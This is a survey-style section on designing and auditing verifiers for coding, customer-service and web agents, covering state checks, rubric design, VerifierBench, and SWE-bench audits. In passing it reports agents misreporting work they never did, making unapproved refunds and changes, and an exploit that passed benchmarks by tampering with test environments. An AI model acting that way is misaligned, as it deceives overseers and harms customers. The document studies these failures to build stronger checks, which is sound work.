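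### From intention to specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) distinguish two gaps that a proof checker cannot close. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if expert specifications are needed, but their evidence comes mostly from other people's studies.

One gap is between a program and its formal model. When an AI rewrites code in a formal language, any proof is about the rewritten version, which may leave out an error path. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the paper that describes Etcd's underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Nearly all the formal models written by leading AI models were valid in form, but they scored only around 46% on conformance to the real code. Tolmach and Klaus prefer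 a verified mechanical translator. A safeguard that takes less work is differential testing, here by running the formal model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The proofs for the 123 libraries largely avoid this gap because they are about the machine code itself, though they still depend on the model of the chip and operating system.

The other gap lies between the specification and what people want. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave a translation model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5%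 were faithful to the original. Language-model judges catch some of these errors, but in a study of specifications for Rust programs, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes a simple automatic check for some of these failures in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can include clauses that state what it guarantees, and the check requires at least one of them to refer to a definition in the specification. This catches code whose proof has no link to the specification, but it misses definitions that are true of everything. It would also miss a subtler mistake, such as writing "more than $100" in the discount rule when the shop meant "$100 or more". A function proved to meet that specification would overcharge every customer with a $100 order.

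For now, people have to close this gap by reading. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how agents write the proofs for a cryptographic library used in Windows, while people review the formal versions of the standards and the main properties. At the cryptography company Succinct, people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* notes that a full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean, though this was much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

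### A build procedure

Applied to the bug that lets people log in with an empty password, these accounts suggest the following steps.

1. Write down the requirement before the agent starts: only an account's exact password may open it. Someone who knows what the website should do must read this statement, and if the team wants a proof, also the formal version and every definition it uses.
2. Write tests from the requirement and run them on the unrepaired website. The test of the empty password must fail there. Liu and colleagues likewise ran every task without an agent to confirm that the starting state did not already pass. Then block the agent from editing the tests.
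3. Fix the bug by hand on a fresh machine and confirm that the verifier accepts the fix. Repeat this with a second correct fix, written differently. If the verifier rejects it, the tests probably depend on details that the requirement leaves open.
4. Submit fixes that are wrong: one that still accepts a single space, one that rejects every login, and a selection of planted bugs. The share that pass is a first, rough estimate of the FPR.
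5. Make the verifier calculate every result itself. If the agent's patch comes with a report that all tests passed, ignore the report and run them again.
6. Where wrong fixes still pass, add a different kind of check. A property-based test could change the correct password in thousands of ways and confirm that none of the altered versions opens the account.
7. When agents start work, read some accepted patches as well as rejected ones. Begin the rejections with those where several agents failed in the same way.
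8. After repairing a defect in the verifier, score the old patches again. If the repair also changed what the task description tells the agent, run the agents again too, since they were working from different instructions.

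## Engineering accounts: building verifiers for completed tasks

A verifier can run a coding agent's patch, but an agent that cancels a booking leaves only a message, a log of its actions and some changed records, which may contradict one another. There are usually several correct ways to do such a task, so a verifier can't simply compare the agent's actions with a reference solution. The agent may also report work it never did or make changes nobody asked for. On the open web, a site may block an agent that has done nothing wrong, for example with a CAPTCHA.

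### Message, tool calls and database

Suppose a customer with two bookings asks an agent to cancel the one in June. A *message check* accepts the work if the agent says it has cancelled the booking. A *tool-call check* accepts it if the agent called the cancellation tool and got no error. A *state check* compares the database after the run with the expected records.

| What the agent did | Message check | Tool-call check | State check |
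|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the June booking | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Reported a cancellation it never made | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Cancelled the other booking by mistake | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Cancelled both bookings | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Cancelled the June booking but promised a refund that the fare rules out | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only the run in the top row is correct. A stricter tool-call check could compare booking numbers, but the team would have to anticipate every call that might do damage. Requiring a fixed sequence of calls would reject correct runs because, as Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* points out, an agent might read the support ticket first, skip a redundant lookup or retry a failed one, and still get the right result.

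The state check misses the false promise in the bottom row because the promise is not in the database. For requirements like this, Microsoft asks a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply tells the customer that a quiet room is not guaranteed.

### Runs that look finished

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures the weaker checks miss. They used ThinkingBox, a test environment in which agents deal with simulated customers and employees of five fictional companies. Each attempt at one of its 507 tasks runs on its own copy of the databases, with the same starting records. A program then compares the databases with the expected final state to find missing, wrong and extra changes, regardless of the steps the agent took.

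Twelve models made 121,680 valid attempts, of which 79,853 failed. The researchers then applied three weaker checks to the failures:

| Conditions for acceptance | Share of failed runs accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a closing message and no question | 85% |
| It also called at least one tool that changes records | 81% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67% |

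Even if the strictest of these checks accepted every correct run, only 44% of the runs it accepted would be correct, compared with 34% of all runs. Among the failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in a record, 43% made an unwanted change and 25% left out a required one.

Reading every tool response would probably catch more failures, because in most of them the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty search. In one run, an employee asked for wider access to an internal system. The tool returned an error because the employee already had narrower access, but the agent said it had upgraded the access. An error doesn't prove that a run failed, though, since the agent can recover from it.

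Other failures involve no error. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay an overdue bill. The agent looked up the account, found two extensions in the past year, the maximum for that customer, and granted a third. Every call that changed a record succeeded. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wanted to make a change to a $1,450 hotel booking that required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval and refunded money. The traveller would have been pleased, so customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for a state check.

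The comparison needs a single correct final state, so Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible endings. It also treats every mismatch as a failure, regardless of severity. In one failed run, a customer asked about a missing parcel, got an accurate answer and said the matter was solved, but the agent did not put the ticket on hold, which company policy required. The verifier counts this the same as an unauthorised refund, which is a much more serious fault. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verifier does not check the final message, so an agent that does the work but misreports it still passes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to 224 office tasks, such as scheduling and file management.

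At runtime nobody has prepared the expected database. A company can instead write rules that hold for any cancellation: the requested booking is now cancelled, the refund matches the fare, and nothing else has changed except the support ticket. Someone still has to turn the company's policy into such rules. A later section covers state checks that AI agents write.

An accurate state check helps some agents more than others. Over 20 attempts per task, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 476 tasks but every time on only 68, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 401 and every time on 241. Retrying until the check passes would therefore solve more tasks with Kimi-K3 if the harness can undo failed attempts, but Claude Opus 5 is the safer choice if the harness can't undo them.

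### The Universal Verifier, step by step

When an agent works on someone else's website, the developer usually has no database to query. The evidence is the agent's actions, its screenshots and its final answer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which was built at Microsoft for this situation. It uses a language model in the following steps.

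1. *Write the rubric.* The model lists criteria from the task description alone, before it sees the trajectory. When an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. *Rate the screenshots.* The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. Some older verifiers look only at the last few screenshots and can miss something that appeared earlier.
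3. *Gather evidence.* For each criterion, the model examines the most relevant screenshots and notes what they show.
4. *Settle the conditions.* Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a product is out of stock. The model uses the evidence to decide which ones count.
5. *Score the criteria.* The model scores them once from the action log alone and once with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claims. A difference can reveal an invented detail. One agent reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had read gave 2.8%.
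6. *Look for side effects.* A separate pass searches for lasting changes that nobody requested. For example, an agent that was supposed to compare shipping costs also put the product in the shopping cart.
7. *Judge the outcome.* The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. *Diagnose failures.* The model assigns each failure to one of 24 types and identifies the step where it happened.

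For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this took 65 model calls. Most of them rate screenshots and can run in parallel on a smaller model.

### One rubric and two runs

Suppose the task is to cancel the more expensive of a customer's two hotel bookings, or, if the hotel charges a cancellation fee, to report the fee and leave the booking alone. Neither hotel charges a fee. One agent does everything correctly. Another misreads the prices and cancels the cheaper booking. A badly designed rubric might score them like this:

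| Criterion | Points | Correct run | Wrong booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the more expensive booking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancel the more expensive booking | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| State the cancellation fee | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Link to the hotel's cancellation policy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The correct run gets only 60%, below the 80% that Rosset and colleagues use as a pass mark. It loses two points for a link that the customer never requested, which the researchers call a *phantom criterion*, and two more for not stating a fee that does not exist. The other run shows a *cascading error*, because the agent loses points under two criteria for misreading the prices once. A better rubric drops the link, makes the fee conditional and scores each step by what the agent knew at the time:

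| Criterion | Points | Correct run | Wrong booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the more expensive booking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Check the fee for the booking it identified, and cancel if there is none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| State the fee, if there is one | 2 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Total that applies | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The correct run now gets 100% and the other gets 67%. The developers can also see that the second agent handles cancellations well but misreads prices.

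Phantom criteria, which are requirements the task never stated, changed some verdicts. One task was to find a concert and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and links, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. The same run passed under the improved rubric, with 5 out of 6. Rosset and colleagues credit rubric design with about half of their verifier's total gain in agreement with people.

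### Process and outcome

The agent that cancelled the wrong booking did most of the task correctly, but the customer lost a room they wanted. The Universal Verifier therefore reports two results. The *process score* is the share of applicable rubric points the agent earned, and the *outcome* is whether the customer got what they asked for.

The process and outcome scores can differ when a website blocks the agent. If the hotel's site shows a CAPTCHA and the agent reports the problem and stops, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. If it finds another legitimate way to cancel, it passes both. An agent that gives up after a single failed attempt gets a lower process score because it could have kept trying.

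A team comparing two agents may want the process score, which depends less on which websites were working that day. A company deciding whether to tell a customer that a booking is cancelled needs the outcome score. On WebTailBench, a collection of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of tasks on process but only 39.9% on outcome. Blocked websites may not explain the whole gap, since an agent can lose a fifth of its points and still pass on process.

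Developers can make a similar distinction in an environment they control. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the OpenEnv version of ThinkingBox reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 trajectories with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the other 106, with two people on each. The researchers compared their verifier with two earlier language-model judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager. These are the results for outcome:

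| Verifier | Kappa, in-house | FPR | False rejections | Kappa, external | FPR | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |

The two older judges ran on older models. When the researchers moved them to GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, the judges' false positive rates fell to between 7% and 28%. But the judges also rejected more correct work, and neither reached a kappa above 0.43, so a verifier's design seems to matter as well as its model.

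For the running example's agent, which succeeds on 30% of tasks, the in-house error rates would give a precision of 97% and the external error rates 79%. The in-house figure is probably too high, because the lead researcher refined the verifier by testing it on the same 140 trajectories. The external figure equals the precision in the running example, but this verifier rejects three times as much correct work as the example's verifier.

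Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For the external set, the conclusion depends on when the people gave their labels. When the annotators first judged each run, without seeing the verifier's verdict, their kappa with the verifier was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. They then saw the verdict and its reasoning and could change their labels. The 0.58 in the table uses these later labels.

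Many of the label changes may have been corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, until the verifier's output identified a cheaper one in the agent's search results. But 33 of the 34 changed outcome labels moved towards the verifier's verdict, and annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. A fairer test would show annotators arguments for both verdicts without revealing which one the verifier had reached. The choice of labels mostly affects the false rejection rate, which was 62% by the earlier labels. The FPR was 5% before the annotators saw the verdict and 4% after.

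All 246 trajectories also came from one small model, Fara-7B. In the replays described earlier, verifiers accepted more of the mistakes made by stronger models, so a team with a stronger agent should not assume an FPR as low as 1% or even 8%.

The same researchers built the verifier and the benchmark and wrote the guidelines for what counts as success. Some of these guidelines are debatable. For instance, if a user asks an agent to buy something but has not authorised the payment, the agent succeeds by stopping just before paying. An expert applying the guidelines rejected 8 of 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had called successful. A company with different standards would need to label its own sample of runs.

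### Thirty-two experiments and an automated researcher

The human expert needed 32 experiments over three weeks to raise the verifier's kappa from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues then gave the same task to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. It received the program's code and the design principles, but had to write the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts itself. Its kappa levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day, or 5% of the time the expert took. The researchers describe this as about 70% of the expert's quality, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%.

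The expert made larger changes than the automated researcher, which mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases. After seeing the verifier fail many runs over trivial points, the expert added a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones. When the automated researcher started from the expert's best version instead, it found further improvements. The most useful one showed the model the rubric score before it judged the outcome, and required it to name a specific critical fault before failing a run that had scored at least 95%.

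Some of these later gains may be noise. With identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs, so a team that tests each change only once could easily keep a useless one. The automated researcher also had to undo any change that raised the FPR, a safeguard that suits verifiers meant for runtime use.

### Verifiers that inspect the result themselves

A screenshot can show that an agent clicked "Save", but not what the saved file contains. A verifier can find out by inspecting the environment after the agent finishes. To verify that a booking was cancelled, it could log in to the customer's account and check the list of bookings, which is usually much easier than cancelling one.

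In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind called VAGEN. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits the agent's reasoning. If that isn't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only after that runs commands or operates the screen itself.

The researchers tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, using human judgements as the standard. It gave the right verdict on about 93% of runs, both for a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for a weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The best judges that only read the record were right on 85% and 87%. The published figures imply that VAGEN accepted about 5% of the weaker agent's failed runs and 11% of the stronger agent's. This fits the pattern in the replays, but VAGEN also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed the same errors as that agent. The human judgements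 also showed that the benchmark's own test scripts had rejected some correct work.

Inspection takes time. VAGEN needed an average of 17 steps to check a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had itself taken 28 or 29 steps to do the task. VAGEN looked at 12 screenshots and wrote about 1,200 tokens, while a judge that only read the record looked at 14 screenshots and wrote about 800 tokens. The token counts exclude the text that a model rereads at every step. When it could not operate the screen, VAGEN needed only 7 steps but was less accurate.

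A verifier that can operate the environment can also change it. This is a problem when a team takes a majority vote over several checks, because each check should start from the state the agent left. Restoring a saved copy of the machine is slow and takes up storage, and repeating the agent's actions may produce a different result. Cui and colleagues instead barred the verifier from changing files or settings that served as evidence, and ran the checks one after another on the same machine. Majority voting under this restriction improved accuracy further.

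At runtime, a verifier could accidentally cause the damage it is supposed to detect. Giving it a database account that can only read records is a firmer safeguard than a prompt instruction not to change anything. Access through the user interface is harder to restrict, because the page that lists a customer's bookings often has a button for cancelling them.

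## Audits: testing verifiers against known answers

Auditors test a verifier on candidates they already know to be correct or wrong, and count how many correct ones it rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. They do this because reading a verifier's code rarely reveals how often it makes mistakes. The build procedure for the login bug included a small version of this test. A full audit needs more candidates, more varied candidates and more careful labeling.

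### Choosing candidates and settling labels

Suppose a company wants to audit the verifier for its booking agent. For a customer who asks to cancel a June booking, the auditors could prepare these runs:

| Candidate | Label | What a mistaken verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: cancels the June booking and confirms it | Correct | The verifier or its environment is broken |
| Alternative: reads the fare rules first, then cancels and confirms in other words | Correct | The verifier insists on one route or wording |
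| Nearly correct: cancels the June booking but refunds the wrong card | Wrong | The verifier does not check the refund |
| Empty: does nothing | Wrong | The starting state already passes |
| Deceptive: does nothing but writes "cancelled" in the support ticket | Wrong | The verifier relies on the agent's claims |

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built sets like this for 222 agent tasks. Together, the sets contain 222 reference solutions, 1,344 other correct solutions, 2,629 solutions with ordinary errors and 798 attempts to deceive the verifier. The researchers labelled each candidate from the task's requirements before they ran any verifier, so the labels did not depend on the verdicts being tested.

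Programs can produce many candidates automatically. Zhang and colleagues make wrong candidates by removing a step from a reference solution or slightly shifting a value, and make correct ones by adding a harmless lookup. The labels still need checking, because a change that looks damaging may do no harm. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the researchers altered the reference solution or its output in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. The researchers examined these 44 and concluded that 34 met every requirement and 10 were wrong. If the 89 rejected results were all wrong, the tests' FPR on these candidates was 10%. Assuming that every alteration did damage would have raised the estimate to 33%.

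### The six checks of Verifier4Verifier

Yin and colleagues call their screening procedure Verifier4Verifier. For the booking verifier, its six checks would work like this:

1. *Replay.* Run the verifier on every candidate and compare its verdicts with the labels. If it rejects the run that read the fare rules first, someone returns to the task's requirements to decide whether the verifier or the label is at fault.
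2. *Repeatability.* Run it again on the same candidate from the same starting state. The verdict must not change. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge used by the benchmark MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when they gave it identical input twice.
3. *Provenance.* Link every recorded verdict to the exact candidate and version of the verifier that produced it. If a developer edits the refund rule on Tuesday, Monday's verdicts no longer count.
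4. *Label consistency.* Look for candidates that appear identical to the verifier but have opposite labels. A verifier that sees only the database, for example, cannot correctly judge both an honest run and one that differs only by a false promise in its message.
5. *Trivial baselines.* Try three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The candidates must expose all three. Without the alternative run in the table, the third would get a perfect score.
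6. *Mutation testing.* Remove or weaken one check in the verifier, such as the one for the refund. At least one candidate must now get a different verdict. If none does, the set has no run that tests the refund check.

The auditors assess their candidates with the mutation testing described earlier, but plant the bugs in the verifier instead of in a program. Yin and colleagues used 1,410 combinations of a task and a planted change, and their candidates exposed the change in every one.

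Replay and repeatability can find faults in the verifier, while the other four checks mainly test the audit itself. The researchers began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. On the 222 that remain, every label matches the original verifier's verdict. Yin and colleagues caution that this agreement does not prove either one right, since whoever wrote the label may have misread a requirement in the same way as whoever wrote the verifier. (A later section covers how well AI-written verifiers did on these tasks.)

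### Certification gates

Zhang and colleagues also needed trustworthy verdicts, to serve as the standard for verifiers that AI agents write. They certify a task only if it passes a series of gates, which overlap with the six checks:

| Requirement | Verifier4Verifier | Veritas gates |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts the reference solution | Yes | Yes |
| The candidates expose a verifier that always gives the same verdict | Yes | Yes |
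| They expose a verifier that accepts only the reference solution | Yes | Not required |
| They expose the removal of a check | Yes | Yes |
| People resolve conflicts between labels and verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated runs give the same verdict | Yes | Yes, three runs |
| Records tie each verdict to exact versions | Yes | Not required |
| Identical evidence never has opposite labels | Yes | Not required |

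The third row matters a great deal for code. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues used up to three candidates per task: the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing. Of 140 tasks, 138 passed every gate. But none of the candidates was a different correct fix, so tests that rejected every fix except the reference would also have passed the gates. OpenAI found many tests with nearly this fault in the same benchmark, as described below. Zhang and colleagues call certification necessary but not sufficient. On Terminal-Bench, they did not run the gates for removed checks and repeated runs.

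Their audit of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a bank, used more varied candidates, and only 89 of 146 tasks passed. On 33 others, the official verifier rejected an idle agent but caught only 53% of nearly correct runs on average. On the remaining 24, all for the airline, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. For example, a customer might demand a refund that their fare doesn't allow, and the agent should refuse and explain. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the database comparison. On 23 of these 24 tasks, the verifier checked nothing else, so the idle agent got full marks.

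### How many wrong candidates an audit needs

A verifier that rejects every wrong candidate in an audit may still have an FPR above zero, because the audit may not have included a candidate that it would wrongly accept. If the true FPR is f, the probability that the verifier rejects all of n independent wrong candidates is (1 − f)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the verifier rejects all of 100 wrong candidates, the auditors can therefore be 95% confident that its FPR is below 3%.

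For the running example's agent, which is right 30% of the time, 99% precision required an FPR below 0.39%. Showing that takes 3/0.0039, or about 770 wrong candidates, if the verifier accepts none of them. Each false acceptance raises the number:

| Wrong candidates accepted | 95% upper bound on the FPR | Wrong candidates needed to show an FPR below 0.39% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 770 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1,220 |
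| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,620 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1,990 |

A team that repairs the verifier after finding a false acceptance has to restart the audit with new candidates, because the repaired verifier will do well on the cases that prompted the repair.

The rule also assumes that the candidates are independent and resemble the agent's real mistakes. Ten near misses made from one reference solution provide less information than ten mistakes on ten different tasks, so the 3,427 wrong candidates in VerifierBench, which come from only 222 tasks, provide less than 3,427 independent ones would. Constructed candidates are good for finding a verifier's faults, but the agent's own failures are better for estimating an FPR. The agent with a 30% success rate would produce 770 failures in about 1,100 attempts.

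A team that only needs to know the precision for one agent can label just the attempts the verifier accepts. If people examine 300 accepted attempts and find none wrong, then by the same rule precision is above 99%, with 95% confidence. A verifier accurate enough for that target would accept about 300 of the 1,100 attempts, so nobody has to read the other 800, but the result applies only to that agent.

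In an audit reported in *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators rescored 480 trajectories that a judge had accepted, 30 from each of 16 applications, without seeing the judge's scores. They found 475 full successes, five partial successes and no outright failures. If the sample is representative, outright failures make up at most about 0.6% of accepted trajectories, with 95% confidence. Counting partial successes as faulty, the observed rate is 1.0% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.2%. The paper gives the observed 1.0% as the upper limit. All these percentages are shares of accepted trajectories, so none of them is an FPR, which is the share of failed trajectories that a judge accepts.

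### SWE-bench: two rounds of screening

SWE-bench takes its tests from the patches that fixed the reported bugs, so the tests often depend on details of those patches. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that requires a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the bug report.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on whether its description was clear and whether its tests might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. It found that 61.1% of the tasks had potentially unfair tests and 68.3% failed the screening overall. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Keeping the most severe rating also removes sound tasks. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of the sound tasks, three reviewers would discard about 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledged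 that the filter was probably overzealous but preferred a smaller, cleaner benchmark.

The screening looked mainly for false rejections. Reviewers had no rating for tests that were too easy to pass and could only mention the problem in a comment. This may be why the screening missed such tests, which Yu and colleagues later exposed with stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite *UTBoost*, which found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks accepted wrong patches.

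Many false rejections survived as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed, partly because three people had reviewed each one. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. (The auditors deliberately chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest.)

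In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one of these tasks, the original patch fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent includes only one.

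A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of reference patches. It concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

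In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, about five months after it was made, and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each task, found 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

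The best model's pass rate on the same tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes, guessed what the tests checked for or reproduced a memorised answer. A team that removes only the tasks its model fails will therefore keep many faulty ones. OpenAI now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

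### Missing evidence and altered tests

A test framework may skip a test, for example because a program the test needs is not installed. A skipped test provides no evidence that the work is correct, but Yin and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench's program for reading test results counted skipped tests as passes. This affected 35 of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks they had collected. In another task, the verifier was supposed to confirm that a web page did not trigger a pop-up alert, but it also passed the page when the browser failed to start. The verifier for the remaining task gave inconsistent verdicts. Because of these faults, the researchers dropped all 37 tasks, along with three SWE-bench Verified tasks in which a patch that changed nothing could get full marks if the test report was empty.

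In most of these cases the verifier treated missing evidence as success. A simple safeguard is to list the required tests and accept a candidate only if each one ran and passed.

A more serious weakness is running the tests in an environment that the agent or its patch can change, because an agent can exploit this deliberately. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in such an environment and relied on the output. A safer design moves the agent's work to a clean environment with trusted copies of the tests, much as FrontierMath Erdős does for proofs, and records the results where the submitted code can't reach them.

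AI agents can help find defects like these, but they also raise many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had one examine the grading programs for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 survived a second agent's attempt to refute them. The researchers then built candidates to demonstrate 70 of these, and 36 behaved as predicted. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' own environment. At least one defect was demonstrated in 27 of the 82 tasks. One grading program compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

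### AgentRewardBench and its disputed labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of verifiers that are language models. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories (the same ones that Huang later reanalysed) from four web-browsing agents, and the researchers compared 12 judges with those labels. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision and accepted 83% of successful runs. The benchmarks' own rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but accepted only 56% of successful runs. One rule rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the rule accepted only the name alone.

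Many of the judges' errors came from accepting what the agent said. One agent, asked to buy a box of cereal, put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another run, an agent miscounted the rows on the screen and opened the wrong product page, and the judge repeated the agent's mistaken description.

The 70% precision figure depends on the agents as well as the judges. The experts labeled only about 27% of the agents' runs as successful, so the best judge's results imply an FPR of around 14%. That judge's precision would be 93% if its error rates stayed the same and the agent succeeded 70% of the time. In practice it would probably be lower, since stronger agents' mistakes tend to be harder to spot.

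Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the trajectories. General-purpose language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but accepted only 35% to 65% of successful runs, so at least part of the improvement came from stricter judging. Kev-4B, a small model specialised for such decisions, accepted 88% of successful runs with a precision of 65%.

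The experts' labels are also uncertain. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues disputed 8 of 30 runs labelled successful. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of 27%, but this figure is the share of runs labelled successful that the expert considered failures. With 30 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 46%. Some of the disputes may come from Rosset and colleagues' guidelines on what counts as success, though labelling the screenshot run successful looks like a plain mistake.

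If the expert is right and the sample is typical, a flawless judge would reject about a quarter of the runs labelled successful. Some of the newer judges' apparent false rejections may therefore be correct. The expert did not re-examine runs labelled as failures, so there is no comparable estimate of how many of those labels are wrong.

### When experts disagree

Two people who judge the same run sometimes disagree. Annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs labelled by two people in AgentRewardBench and 88.4% in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). Both teams settled disagreements by discussion and gave each run a single label, so the final data don't distinguish contested runs from obvious ones.

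Keeping each annotator's vote lets auditors tell whether a verifier fails on clear cases or only on contested ones. *ScopeBench* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether an agent has exceeded the limits its user set. Five annotators labelled 100 trajectories and agreed unanimously on 68, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Most of its disagreements with the majority were on trajectories that divided the annotators. Because the judge's developers had access to this dataset, the researchers also had an expert label 100 new trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught all 36 violations the expert found but also flagged 14 trajectories the expert considered acceptable.

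Labelling errors limit how low an FPR an audit can demonstrate. Suppose 1% of the candidates labelled incorrect are actually correct. A perfect verifier would accept them and appear to have an FPR of 1%, so the audit could not show that its FPR is below 0.39%, however many candidates were tested. Auditors with a strict target therefore have to recheck every apparent false acceptance. But if they recheck only the cases where the verifier and the label disagree, corrections can only move the labels towards the verifier, and mistakes the two share will remain. Auditors should also recheck a random sample of cases where the two agree.

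People who recheck a verifier's work should reach their own verdict before they see the verifier's. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged each task from its description, tests and reference patch before they read the automatic analysis. Careful human checking can be slow, and *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-using agents, took about 800 hours of labelling by three people, further review and rechecking of the hard cases.

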